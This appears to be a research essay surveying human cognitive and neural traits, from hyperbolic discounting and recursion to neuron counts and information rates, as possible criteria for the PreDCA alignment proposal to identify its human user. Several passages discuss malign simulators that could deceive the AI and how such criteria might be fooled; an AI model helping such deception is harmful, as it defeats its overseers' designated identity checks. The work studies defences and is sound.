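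An exponential discounter never does this. In the exponential formula, V = Ae<sup>−kD</sup>, an extra delay multiplies the value of both payments by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. With k = 0.05 a day, 50 dollars now is worth more than 100 dollars in 20 days, by 50 to 36.8. If both payments are delayed by a further 60 days, the smaller one is still worth more, by 2.49 to 1.83.

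*Neurocognitive function among individuals with problematic social media use* (2026) sets out both formulas and notes that the hyperbola usually fits human data better. But pigeons reverse their preferences too, and in *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails to Encode Deliberative Strategies* (2024) the hyperbolic formula also described the choices of rats. A test for reversals would therefore exclude an ideal exponential planner and admit a pigeon. That trade-off might suit PreDCA. A powerful simulator that kept abandoning its plans would struggle to carry out an attack, so such attackers may well be consistent over time, and mistaking a pigeon for a human would do fairly little harm.

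The test is less useful if many humans fail it. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries about hypothetical sums scaled to local incomes. They looked for five anomalies, including the reversal just described, which they call present bias. All five appeared in every country, but only 54 per cent of people showed at least one. The most common, a tendency to discount gains more than losses, appeared in 40.1 per cent. At least 59.9 per cent therefore did not show the reversal, and a classifier that required it on this questionnaire would reject most of the participants.

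The questionnaire could easily have missed people who do discount hyperbolically. Ruggeri and colleagues define present bias with the example of someone who prefers 500 dollars now to 550 in a year, but 550 in two years to 500 in one. Under the hyperbolic formula, a person makes both choices only if k is between 0.10 and about 0.11 a year. Anyone more or less patient than that chooses consistently on this pair. The survey adjusted its amounts to each person's earlier answers, but it asked only a few questions. An AI with access to the whole policy could try every combination of amounts and delays.

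People differed more within countries than between them. On a scale from 0 to 19, where a higher score means steeper discounting, national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but differences between countries explained at most 20 per cent of the variation in scores and only 2 to 8 per cent of the variation in anomalies. High inflation was associated with steeper discounting but fewer reversals, perhaps because people who always take the money now have no opportunity to be inconsistent.

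The survey also excluded almost a quarter of the people who began it because they failed a check that asked whether they would rather receive a tenth of a month's income now or pay the same amount in a year. Few of them can have wanted to pay, so they were presumably not reading, and inattention is also human behaviour.

### Biases that follow from limited computation

Pigeons, crows and people have all had to make decisions with small brains and little time. Lieder and Griffiths argue that this explains many apparent irrationalities. Their method, resource-rational analysis, starts from the task a mind has to perform, the mental operations available to it and the cost of each operation. It then looks for the best procedure h that can be put together from those operations:

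h* = argmax<sub>h</sub> { E[u(result)] − E[cost of thinking] }

E stands for an average over what might happen and u for how good the result is. The researcher compares the procedure's predictions with people's behaviour and, if they differ, revises the assumptions about the task or the mind. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have mostly solved this equation for people, so people don't have to solve it themselves.

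Suppose a lever on the left pays out 70 per cent of the time and a lever on the right 30 per cent, with exactly one of them paying on each round. Always pulling the left lever wins 70 per cent of rounds. People often match the probabilities instead, pulling the left lever about 70 per cent of the time, which wins only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent. Other animals do the same. Edward Vul and colleagues showed that matching can be the best policy for an agent that decides by imagining outcomes and has many decisions to make. If acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining one outcome, the agent does best to imagine a single outcome and act on it, which produces matching. Their analysis also implies that the agent should think for longer when the stakes rise, and people do pull the better lever more often when they can win more money.

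In another case the theory came before the observation. Lieder and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the best procedure under given costs, and applied it to bets whose payoffs stayed hidden until the player clicked on them. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the program found a shortcut nobody had described, which was to look only at the payoffs for the most likely outcome and take the first bet that was good enough. In a later experiment, people used this shortcut in just those conditions.

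This is a problem for using biases to recognise humans. A program with no human history developed a human habit because it had been given similar limits, and an alien with those limits might develop it too. On this account, such a bias shows that an agent has limited time and computing power, which helps to exclude a superintelligence but not to distinguish the engineer from an alien with similar limits. Lieder and Griffiths cite resource-rational explanations for hyperbolic discounting and for the way people distort probabilities in prospect theory, so neither seems a reliable sign of a human mind.

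The theory may explain too much, because researchers often estimate the mind's limits from the same behaviour they want to explain. With enough freedom to choose those limits, they could make almost any mistake look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge this, want independent measurements of the limits, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. In one line of work on planning, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, but followed the optimal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time.

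### Laws and accidents

That gap suggests looking for more specifically human traits where several procedures work almost equally well. In those cases evolution and learning do little to favour any one procedure, so which one is used may depend on history. The same is true of beliefs that rarely affect anything important.

On present evidence, the general forms of the laws are likely to arise in many bounded agents. These include Weber's law, some limit on working memory, fast and then slow forgetting, the trade-off of speed against accuracy, and probably hyperbolic discounting. The details look more like accidents, such as working memory holding about four items instead of nine, or people waiting too long before deciding about dots. Timescales may also be accidental. In the rat experiment, a delay of eight seconds made the animals as likely to take the immediate reward as the delayed one,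 while people in the 61-country survey chose between payments a year apart. Some of the difference comes from the task, because the rats waited for food and the people imagined money. Loss aversion is hard to place without better evidence on how λ varies and which animals show loss aversion.

Some errors in human perception depend on the environment. People see an almost vertical line as tilted further from vertical than it is. Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker attribute this to how the brain divides limited resources among angles, some of which are much more common than others. The principle could apply to any creature with limited vision, but the angles at which it makes errors would depend on what it usually sees. An alien from a place where most lines are slanted might make the same kind of error at other angles.

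Accidents should identify humans better than laws do, because an unrelated agent has no reason to share them. They distinguish us less well from related species, as the macaques' Weber fraction shows, and they tend to vary more than laws do between people and cultures. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues found in *Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries* that culture affects choices between gambles described in words more than it affects choices learned from experience. Almost all the evidence for prospect theory's effects across countries comes from gambles described in words, which are also hard to use with animals that lack language, such as cats.

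The AI would have to adapt each of these tests to the agent being tested. Fifty dollars means nothing to the cat or the alien, so the AI would need to know what each of them wants, and how much, before it could measure how they discount the future. An error in the inferred utility function could make a consistent agent appear to reverse its preferences, or hide a real reversal.

A single accidental detail of human cognition is weak evidence of a human mind. If working memory could hold anywhere from one to sixteen items, with each number equally likely, one unrelated agent in sixteen would match the human value by luck. A long list of details would be much harder to match by luck, provided they varied independently. An agent that set out to copy the details could still match them, and researchers already train models to reproduce human choices.

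## Abilities that humans have and other animals seem to lack

Macaques judge the number of dots about as precisely as people do, but no macaque has written a sentence or planned a voyage. An ability that every human has and every other animal lacks would let a classifier include humans and exclude other animals. Psychologists and linguists have proposed several such abilities.

Claiming that an ability is unique to humans requires evidence that other species lack it, but researchers have often made such claims before anyone had tested other species. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, give categorical perception as an example. As one speech sound changes gradually into another, listeners hear a sudden switch. This seemed so well suited to speech that researchers took it for a human adaptation, until others found that chinchillas, macaques and birds hear the switch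 too.

### Nested sequences

Hauser and colleagues proposed that recursion is the only part of the language faculty unique to humans. Recursion puts a structure inside another of the same kind. "The cat slept" can become "Mary thinks that the cat slept", and that sentence can go inside another, so there is no longest sentence. Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) considered this a very strong claim and argued that other parts of language are also unique to humans. Hauser and colleagues left open whether words might be unique to humans too, since an average high-school graduate knows up to 60,000 of them.

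Experiments usually test nesting in the middle of a sequence. In "The mouse the cat chased ran", the first noun belongs with the last verb. Early experiments tested only whether animals could tell strings such as AABB from ABAB, which a subject can do by counting. In *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020) used brackets, because each opening bracket belongs with one particular closing bracket.

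Researchers trained their subjects to touch four brackets on a screen in the order { ( ) } or { [ ] }, depending on the trial. They then showed the two inner pairs together for the first time and rewarded any order. Two of the 24 possible orders are nested, ( [ ] ) and [ ( ) ], so random touching would produce a nested order about 8 per cent of the time. A subject who had learned only that opening brackets come early and closing brackets late would produce crossed orders, such as ( [ ) ], as often as nested ones.

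The subjects included adults from the United States and from the Tsimane', an indigenous people in Bolivia. Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, later gave the test to two crows.

| Group | Nested orders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 224 of 240 | 93% |
| Tsimane' adults | 157 of 251 | 63% |
| US children aged 3 to 5 | 217 of 500 | 43% |
| Crows | 80 of 212 | 38% |
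| Macaques | 47 of 180 | 26% |
| Macaques after more training | 49 of 200 | 25% |

The macaques at first seemed to rely on position, because they produced 50 crossed orders and 47 nested ones. After training on two more lists, they produced only 19 crossed orders and 49 nested ones. With brackets they had never seen, one of the three macaques clearly preferred nested orders, by 34 to 16. Ferrigno and colleagues concluded that the capacity to produce nested orders is not unique to humans, although people use it spontaneously and monkeys need more practice.

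A simpler explanation may cover both the crows and the monkeys. The closing brackets had a border in the crows' experiment and, according to Scientific American, in the monkeys' too. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) presents Rey and Fagot's argument that two learned habits would be enough to produce a nested order. The crow would leave bordered symbols until last, so it would peck both opening brackets first. It would then peck the partner of the bracket it had just touched, leaving only the partner of the first bracket to peck last.

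The crows also nested 43 per cent of sequences with three pairs, which Liao and colleagues regard as strong evidence of recursion. But a crow that left the bordered symbols until last and matched the bracket it had just touched would have only two symbols left, and would order them correctly half the time by guessing.

No animal seems to nest its own calls. The closest claims are that some animals combine calls to create a new meaning, as Berthet and colleagues reported in bonobos in 2025. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* (2025) is sceptical of such claims and discusses a simpler explanation for one of them, which concerns the Japanese great tit. This bird gives an alert call followed by a recruitment call, and other tits mob the predator. The calls could be two separate messages, since a bird that hears "danger" and "come here" from the same place already has reason to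 mob. *Utterance evolution* (2026) is more favourable to claims about apes. It describes several ways in which bonobos and chimpanzees combine calls to change or add meaning, but leaves open whether these amount to a special step towards language.

### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) accept that other animals learn relations they can perceive, but argue that only humans reason about relations between relations, regardless of what the objects look like. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

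In a standard test, the subject sees a pair AA and must choose BB over CD, or sees EF and must choose GH over JJ. Apes, baboons and pigeons have passed versions of this test. A subject can also pass by estimating how varied each display is and choosing one with similar variety. Entropy, a measure of this variety in information theory, is log<sub>2</sub> n bits for n different icons and zero for identical ones. Displays of different and identical icons therefore differ by 4 bits when each has 16 icons, but by only 1 bit when each has two.

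Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people on displays of 16 icons, then reduced the sample display to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the two icons were the same but fell to chance when the icons differed, as expected if they were judging how varied the icons were.

Children and chimpanzees also differ in how they learn to count. Hauser and colleagues describe chimpanzees that needed thousands of trials to learn the numerals up to nine, with each number taking as long as the one before. Children also learn the first three or four numbers slowly, but then grasp how the list continues.

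Penn and colleagues claim "compelling evidence of an absence" in animals. That seems too strong, because an ingenious critic can find a perceptual shortcut that would explain success on almost any finite set of displays. An AI that knew the agent's whole policy could determine whether the agent uses the shortcut or the concept by checking every display on which the two would produce different responses.

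Gentner and Christie (2008) agree that relational reasoning is central to human cognition, but they think language and other symbol systems matter as much as inborn capacity. If so, a criterion based on relational reasoning would partly measure whether a person had learned a language.

### What others believe

In a well-known test of whether children understand false beliefs, a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. From about the age of four, children say that Sally will look in the basket. Apes repeatedly failed false-belief tests until Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, tracked the eye movements of 41 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched films.

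In one film, a man watches someone in a gorilla costume hide a stone in one of two boxes. The man leaves the room, the person in the costume takes the stone away, and the man then returns and reaches between the boxes. Thirty apes watched this film, and 22 of them looked at one of the boxes while he reached. Of those 22, 17 looked first at the box where the man would wrongly expect the stone to be. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

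The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that the man's green shirt might have reminded the apes of the right box, so they need not have understood his beliefs. In *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) therefore replaced the man with a green semicircle. Only 22 of 43 apes looked at either box, and 14 of them looked first at the target, a result compatible with chance. The researchers took this as evidence against Heyes's explanation. The first looks support this conclusion only weakly, because 14 of 22 is just three apes fewer than in the original experiment.

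The apes may instead have followed a rule that agents search for things where they last saw them, a possibility that Bugnyar (2017) also discusses in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, tried to rule this out with two barriers that looked identical from a distance. Some apes learned that their barrier was opaque, and others learned that they could see through theirs up close. All the apes then watched a man hide behind such a barrier while the object moved. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked longer at the box where the man would search if he had not seen the object move. However, the study compared only 30 apes, and the two groups did not differ in where they looked first.

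Eye-tracking experiments have also become harder to interpret in humans. *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* (2024) notes that many studies failed to replicate the infant result on which the ape experiment was modelled. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months* (2025), 18-month-olds showed no sign of predicting what a person would do, even when that person's belief was true. The ape evidence doesn't depend entirely on eye movements, though. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues found that apes as a group distinguished true from false beliefs when they could help a person.

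### Shared goals and accumulated skills

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that humans differ from other animals in shared intentionality, the ability to take part in activities with shared goals and intentions, where each partner understands that the other is committed to the same goal. Two people carrying a table through a doorway usually show this ability, but two animals chasing the same prey may each be reacting only to the prey and to the other's movements. An experimenter could test for it by stopping one partner halfway and observing whether the other tries to bring them back to the task.

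Tomasello and Rakoczy claimed that a child who somehow survived alone on a desert island would grow up with cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes.

In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. It was the largest sample of great apes that comparative psychologists had tested, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. The chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, performed much like the children on tasks about the physical world, but the children did better than both ape species on most of the social tasks. To Herrmann and colleagues, the results fit the idea that humans are specialised in dealing with and learning from others, and did not support the idea that humans are simply more intelligent in general.

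Later results suggest the battery is rather coarse. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and got largely the same results as from apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends the comparison to birds. Human testers may also give human children an advantage. In a commentary on *Darwin's mistake*, Gardner objected that the tester could have cued the subject in virtually all the comparisons of children with chimpanzees cited there. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* disputes Tomasello's theory more broadly, using data on mind-reading, helpfulness, imitation and culture.

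Culture is cumulative when each generation builds on earlier innovations, until people have skills that nobody could invent alone in a lifetime. Lind and Jon-And show that finding longer sequences of actions alone quickly becomes impractical. If only one sequence is rewarded, an animal with 10 possible actions needs about 1,000 attempts to find a sequence of three actions and about 10 billion to find a sequence of ten. An animal that watches a skilled companion can avoid most of that search.

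Two studies found that other animals can also learn skills they fail to invent. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) taught such a skill to some chimpanzees, and others picked it up (*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*). Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) found that bumblebees could learn from trained demonstrators how to open a two-step puzzle box (*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*).

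Humans supplied the innovation in both cases, so neither experiment shows animals accumulating their own innovations. Apes also fail to learn some skills from others. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees*, four chimpanzees saw people demonstrate how to make and use sharp stone tools but didn't learn to do it.

Cumulative culture is an awkward criterion for PreDCA because it is a property of groups, while the protocol classifies agents one at a time. The AI would have to work out what the engineer could learn from others, and perhaps what she could add to their culture. Her policy covers those possibilities even if she has lived alone since childhood.

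### Imagined pasts and futures

Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis proposed that only humans can mentally relive events from their own past and imagine events in their own future. One demanding test is whether an agent prepares for a need it doesn't yet feel. A person who buys bread for breakfast straight after a large dinner passes this test.

*Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that chimpanzees seem to build their night nests in the direction of the tree where they will feed the next morning. They might be planning, or they might be acting out of habit after often finding breakfast near such nests. Lind and Jon-And cite computer models of associative learning that reproduce patterns of planning in animals and the kind of memory that helps an animal recover stored food.

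The theory is about inner experience, so behaviour may never confirm or refute it. This matters less for a classifier, provided that humans and animals reliably behave differently. But nobody seems to have identified a planning task that all humans pass and all animals fail.

### Where to draw the line

Most of these differences now look like differences of degree, so a criterion would need a threshold. The bracket experiment shows that choosing one would be hard. Ferrigno and colleagues estimated how likely a member of each group was to use a recursive strategy on a given trial. The estimates were 0.82 for US adults, 0.41 for Tsimane' adults, 0.27 for US children and 0.22 for the macaques after extra training. The gap between the two groups of adults is larger than the gap between the Tsimane' adults and the macaques. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude a typical Tsimane' adult, and a threshold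 of 0.2 would include a typical macaque from the experiment.

The Tsimane' participants had no formal mathematics and could not read, so unfamiliarity with the task may explain much of the gap. But deeper nesting is difficult for many people. In *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, participants practised sequences with up to three levels of nesting, and only about 40 per cent correctly processed the first sequence with four. Infants and some disabled people would be at particular risk of failing almost any of these tests.

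Using several tests together creates a trade-off between rejecting humans and accepting other animals. If 2 per cent of humans failed each of six tests, and the failures were independent, a classifier that required a pass on all six would reject about 11 per cent of humans. One that required only a single pass would reject almost no humans, but would probably accept some apes and crows.

The gap between humans and living animals is also partly a result of extinction. Our lineage split from that of chimpanzees about six million years ago, and Hauser and colleagues point out that a sharp difference between living species could have evolved gradually. PreDCA in its original form might still have to classify the extinct intermediate creatures.

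### Animals as a sample of possible minds

Even a perfect survey of Earth's animals would reveal little about how common an ability is among intelligent aliens or machines. Suppose psychologists tested 300 species and none had the ability. This would be good evidence that the ability is rare if the species were a random sample of all possible agents, since a sample of that size would miss an ability shared by 1 per cent of agents only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05). But Earth's species are not a random sample, because they all share ancestors and a planet.

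Evolution on Earth suggests that useful abilities can arise more than once. Hauser and colleagues give the example of human and octopus eyes, which evolved separately but are very similar because both have to focus an image. If the crows do use recursion, it may have evolved separately in birds and primates. Hauser and colleagues also suggest that human grammar may be close to an optimal way of linking thought to speech and hearing. If so, an alien with thoughts to express might arrive at a similar grammar.

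Machines are an even clearer problem for the proposal in *Darwin's mistake*. Penn and colleagues define the human difference as how closely a mind approximates a physical symbol system, which stores structures of symbols and manipulates them by rules. Any ordinary computer is such a system, so a criterion based on this ability alone would rank some software above people.

Malign simulators would probably meet these criteria too. To deceive the AI, a simulator must reason about false beliefs and plan ahead. A civilisation with enough computing power to simulate our world almost certainly built its technology on the work of earlier generations. These abilities could help exclude the cat, but accepting her would do little harm.

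Limits on an ability may be better evidence of a human mind than the ability itself. A short computer program can match brackets nested a thousand deep, but people lose track of a sentence after a few levels of nesting. *The language faculty that wasn't* attributes people's difficulty to limits on how they learn sequences in general and to their experience of their own language. An agent that understood a sentence with forty levels of nesting on first hearing would probably not be human.

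## Structure and limits of the human brain

People presumably lose track of deeply nested sentences because of how their brains work, so a classifier might work better if it tested for features of the brain itself. Kosoy suggested giving the classifier "a very rough neuroscience-based model of humans" but didn't specify what the model should contain.

Such a model could describe the brain at three levels. The physical level covers what the brain is made of, including its cells and the energy they use. The architectural level covers how the parts fit together: the areas and their wiring, the rules by which connections change during learning, and the drives present from birth. The functional level covers what the brain computes, regardless of its materials or design. For example, a pocket calculator and an abacus can both be used to add 17 and 25, although they are made and designed differently.

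### Cells and energy

Neuroscientists usually say that a human brain has 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the figure to a 2009 study of four male brains, and works out from the published statistics that the individual counts were about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. With so few brains, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he found used the same method on five female brains and gave counts between 62 and 72 billion. Nobody knows why the two results differ so much, because the brains differed in age and weight as well as sex, and came from different laboratories.

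Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity of the human brain*. But a criterion requiring at least 60 billion neurons would also include elephants. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, 97.5 per cent of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

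Counting only neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, works better. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion for humans and 6 to 11 billion for whales and elephants. But *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies in which individual human counts ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, from 10 to 25 billion and from 14.7 to 32 billion. Some of this variation probably comes from the counting methods, but a threshold low enough to include everyone in those studies would also include some whales or elephants.

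The human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body needs at rest. A criterion that capped power use at a few hundred watts would exclude a data centre but not a cat or a laptop.

### Wiring and innate structure

The arrangement of the brain might be more distinctive than its size. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees, according to figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann that *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* repeats. (The neocortex is most of the cortex in mammals. Brodmann's measurements are about a century old, and anatomists still argue about how unusual the human proportion is.)

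Most of the brain's architecture is much older than our species. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, finds no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental neurobiological principle that a mouse brain lacks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes how the main brain rhythms stayed at much the same frequencies while mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki suggests that muscles may determine these frequencies, because their basic proteins are similar in all mammals and commands from the brain have to reach them on time. A test for these rhythms might exclude an alien with very different muscles, but it wouldn't exclude other mammals.

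Recent maps show the brain's wiring in far more detail. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons send signals. Most connected pairs of neurons shared a single synapse, but a few shared dozens. The MICrONS project's 2025 map of a similar volume of mouse cortex contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. Its researchers also recorded neurons' activity and found that neurons with similar responses to images were more likely to be connected. A rough model could include a short rule like this. The human sample came from one patient, so it can't show which details all humans share.

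Zador distinguishes innate scaffolding from the content that experience adds to it. People have a cortical area that specialises in faces, and damage to it permanently impairs face processing. That area is part of the scaffolding, while the engineer's memory of her sister's face is content. The specialisation seems to begin early. *Complex computation from developmental priors* cites work in which humans recognised face-like objects in the womb. Monkeys have a similar area, though, and Zador cites evidence that monkeys preferred faces the first time they saw any.

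More specific innate habits might separate humans from related species. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. If humans have innate drives this specific, a classifier could use them for the same reason it could use the accidental details of human memory and choice.

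### How long the description would be

A model of the brain could be as long as a list of every synapse or as short as a few rules. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate the size of the list by multiplying about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses by 5 bits for the strength of each. The result is 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, or 62.5 terabytes, which they round to 50. Their estimate leaves out which neurons the synapses connect. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so adding the receiving neuron for every synapse would bring the list to around 500 terabytes.

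The genome is far shorter, at about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. This is an upper limit for the inherited DNA sequence, because compression might shorten it, and much of the sequence has nothing to do with the brain. The figure doesn't strictly limit the description of a newborn's brain, because development also requires a cell to read the DNA and a womb for the child to grow in.

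Learning may add surprisingly little information. Zheng and Meister estimate that people can take in and remember at most about 10 bits a second. At that rate, someone who learned for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, or just under 4 gigabytes.

One objection is that the brain also absorbs information unconsciously. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. Even when the kittens tilted their heads, they saw line orientations spanning only about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. If their visual cortex adapted perfectly, it learned log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is only one kind of unconscious learning. Zheng and Meister accept that a faster route is conceivable but know of no convincing proposal for one.

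On these figures, DNA and a lifetime of learning together take about 5 gigabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the space that the synaptic strengths alone would need. Chance during growth accounts for some of the difference. A branch of a neuron in the engineer's cortex may be where it is because of chance rather than her genes or experience, and an identical twin would have the branch somewhere else. A full description of her adult brain would have to include all such accidents. A criterion that required an exact match to that description would exclude every other human, and would exclude the engineer too once she had learned something new.

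### The genomic bottleneck

Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the compression of innate wiring into a genome too small to list it. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compare humans with the worm *C. elegans*. A table of all possible connections between the worm's 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. The human cortex would need at least 10<sup>15</sup> bits, five or six orders of magnitude more than the human genome contains.

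Our genome must therefore hold rules for growing connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to build a grid of any size. Other rules depend on chemical markers on cell surfaces, which growing nerve fibres use to find their targets.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much a small set of rules could achieve. They trained an artificial neural network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, with only about 2,000 parameters, served as its genome. The small network took the labels of two neurons in the large one and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the two networks in turn, so that the large one would end up with connections that the small one could produce.

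With 322-fold compression, a large network built entirely from a small network's output recognised 94 per cent of digits before any further training, compared with about 98 per cent for an ordinary trained network. With 1,038-fold compression, it recognised 79 per cent. Shuffling the connection strengths reduced accuracy to 10 per cent, no better than guessing.

So a description hundreds of times shorter than the full wiring can preserve most of what a network does, at least on an easy task. The brain would need much greater compression, by a factor of about 160,000, to fit 10<sup>15</sup> bits into 6.2 billion. The digit rules were also rather narrow. When Shuvaev and colleagues used them to set the initial connections of a network learning to classify pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections.

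Nobody has written out the equivalent rules for the human brain. A rough model could leave out most of them, because it only has to distinguish human brains from other minds, whereas the genome has to build a brain. The model should describe the rules and broad layout that nearly all humans share, and allow for differences that come from learning and chance.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister propose a limit on how fast people make choices that affect a task. An expert typist, for example, produces two words a second, which is ten letters at five letters a word. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. How hard she hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

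The same reasoning works without moving fingers. A Rubik's cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, and a champion who solved one blindfolded had looked at it for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 65/5.5 = 11.8 bits a second. Zheng and Meister collected rates for many other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response in a laboratory | about 5 |
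| Playing Tetris | about 7 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

These rates differ by a factor of ten, and several of them come from champions. Ordinary people are often slower. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in one study typed 51 words a minute on average, which is about 4 bits a second.

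The result also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for its words. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that he found Zheng and Meister's argument convincing for conscious tasks, but objected that they leave out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and walking. Including those signals, he said, would raise the rate enormously. Jiang similarly distinguishes the simple decision to turn a face of a Rubik's cube from the many details that muscles, reflexes and the sense of touch handle, which the measure ignores. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, had already objected that earlier claims of a constant human rate relied on simple tasks with a few separate options.

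To measure the rate, the AI would first have to know the agent's goal, as with tests of discounting. For example, a pianist chooses how hard to press each key, but for a typist that force is noise. The rate is also more useful as a maximum than as a minimum, because nobody has properly compared species. Zheng and Meister found no measurement for a whole fly or a cat, but they calculated 0.62 bits a second for one dimension of a fly's flight from published data on how flies steer.

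Even a maximum rate depends on how fast the brain or program runs. An emulation of the engineer running a thousand times faster than her brain would make choices at about 10,000 bits a second, while a simulator on slow hardware might make fewer than ten. A ratio would avoid this problem, because speeding up the whole brain would leave it unchanged. Zheng and Meister divide the roughly 10<sup>9</sup> bits a second that the senses gather by the 10 that behaviour uses, and get a "sifting number" of about 10<sup>8</sup>. A high ratio may not be distinctively human, though, as they suspect that insects also discard most of what their neurons detect.

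### Artificial networks with brain-like features

A functional test could also compare the features a mind extracts from what it sees. Some cells in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. When Shuvaev and colleagues compressed their digit network, it developed striped filters that seemed to resemble the patterns those cells prefer. The uncompressed network's filters looked more like whole digits. Zador mentions other algorithms that use unlabelled data to learn features like those of the visual system. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that artificial networks trained to recognise objects could predict how neurons in a monkey's higher visual areas would respond, even though their training used no brain data.

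Engineers deliberately built in some of the similarities between image-recognition networks and the brain. The retina repeats about a hundred types of neuron across the visual field, and many of these networks reuse one small set of connections at every point in a picture. Other similarities seem to arise because the network and the brain solve the same problem. In both cases, a match in early vision is poor evidence that an agent is human, and we can infer little from it about how the agent reasons or what it wants.

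### Whether the AI can find a neuron

Martín Soto, in his critique of PreDCA, argued that designers can use only the computational properties of human cognition. Using physical properties would require solving the ontology identification problem, which is how to match human concepts to the terms of the AI's world model. The brain's neuron count, about 86 billion, takes only about 37 bits to write down, but the AI can't use it without knowing what a neuron is. One hypothesis may describe the world as quantum fields and another as cells on a grid, and neither contains anything labelled "neuron". Soto also worried that any definition would be a proxy that an attacker could satisfy without being human.

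Using computational properties avoids much of this difficulty because PreDCA already works out which programs are running under each hypothesis. The AI can examine an agent's choices without knowing what the agent is made of.

Physical criteria would be very effective against malign simulators if the AI could apply them. The simulators in Christiano's argument live in other universes, where biological neurons may be impossible. A reliable test for neurons would exclude them even if they had learned to reason as we do, whereas a functional test might accept them.

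A simulator that copies the workshop may also copy the engineer's brain cell by cell. If the test accepts simulated neurons, anyone with enough computing power can produce them. If it rejects them, the AI finds no human user in the malign hypothesis and discards it, as the designers want. But the AI would also reject the real engineer if her world turned out to be a harmless simulation.

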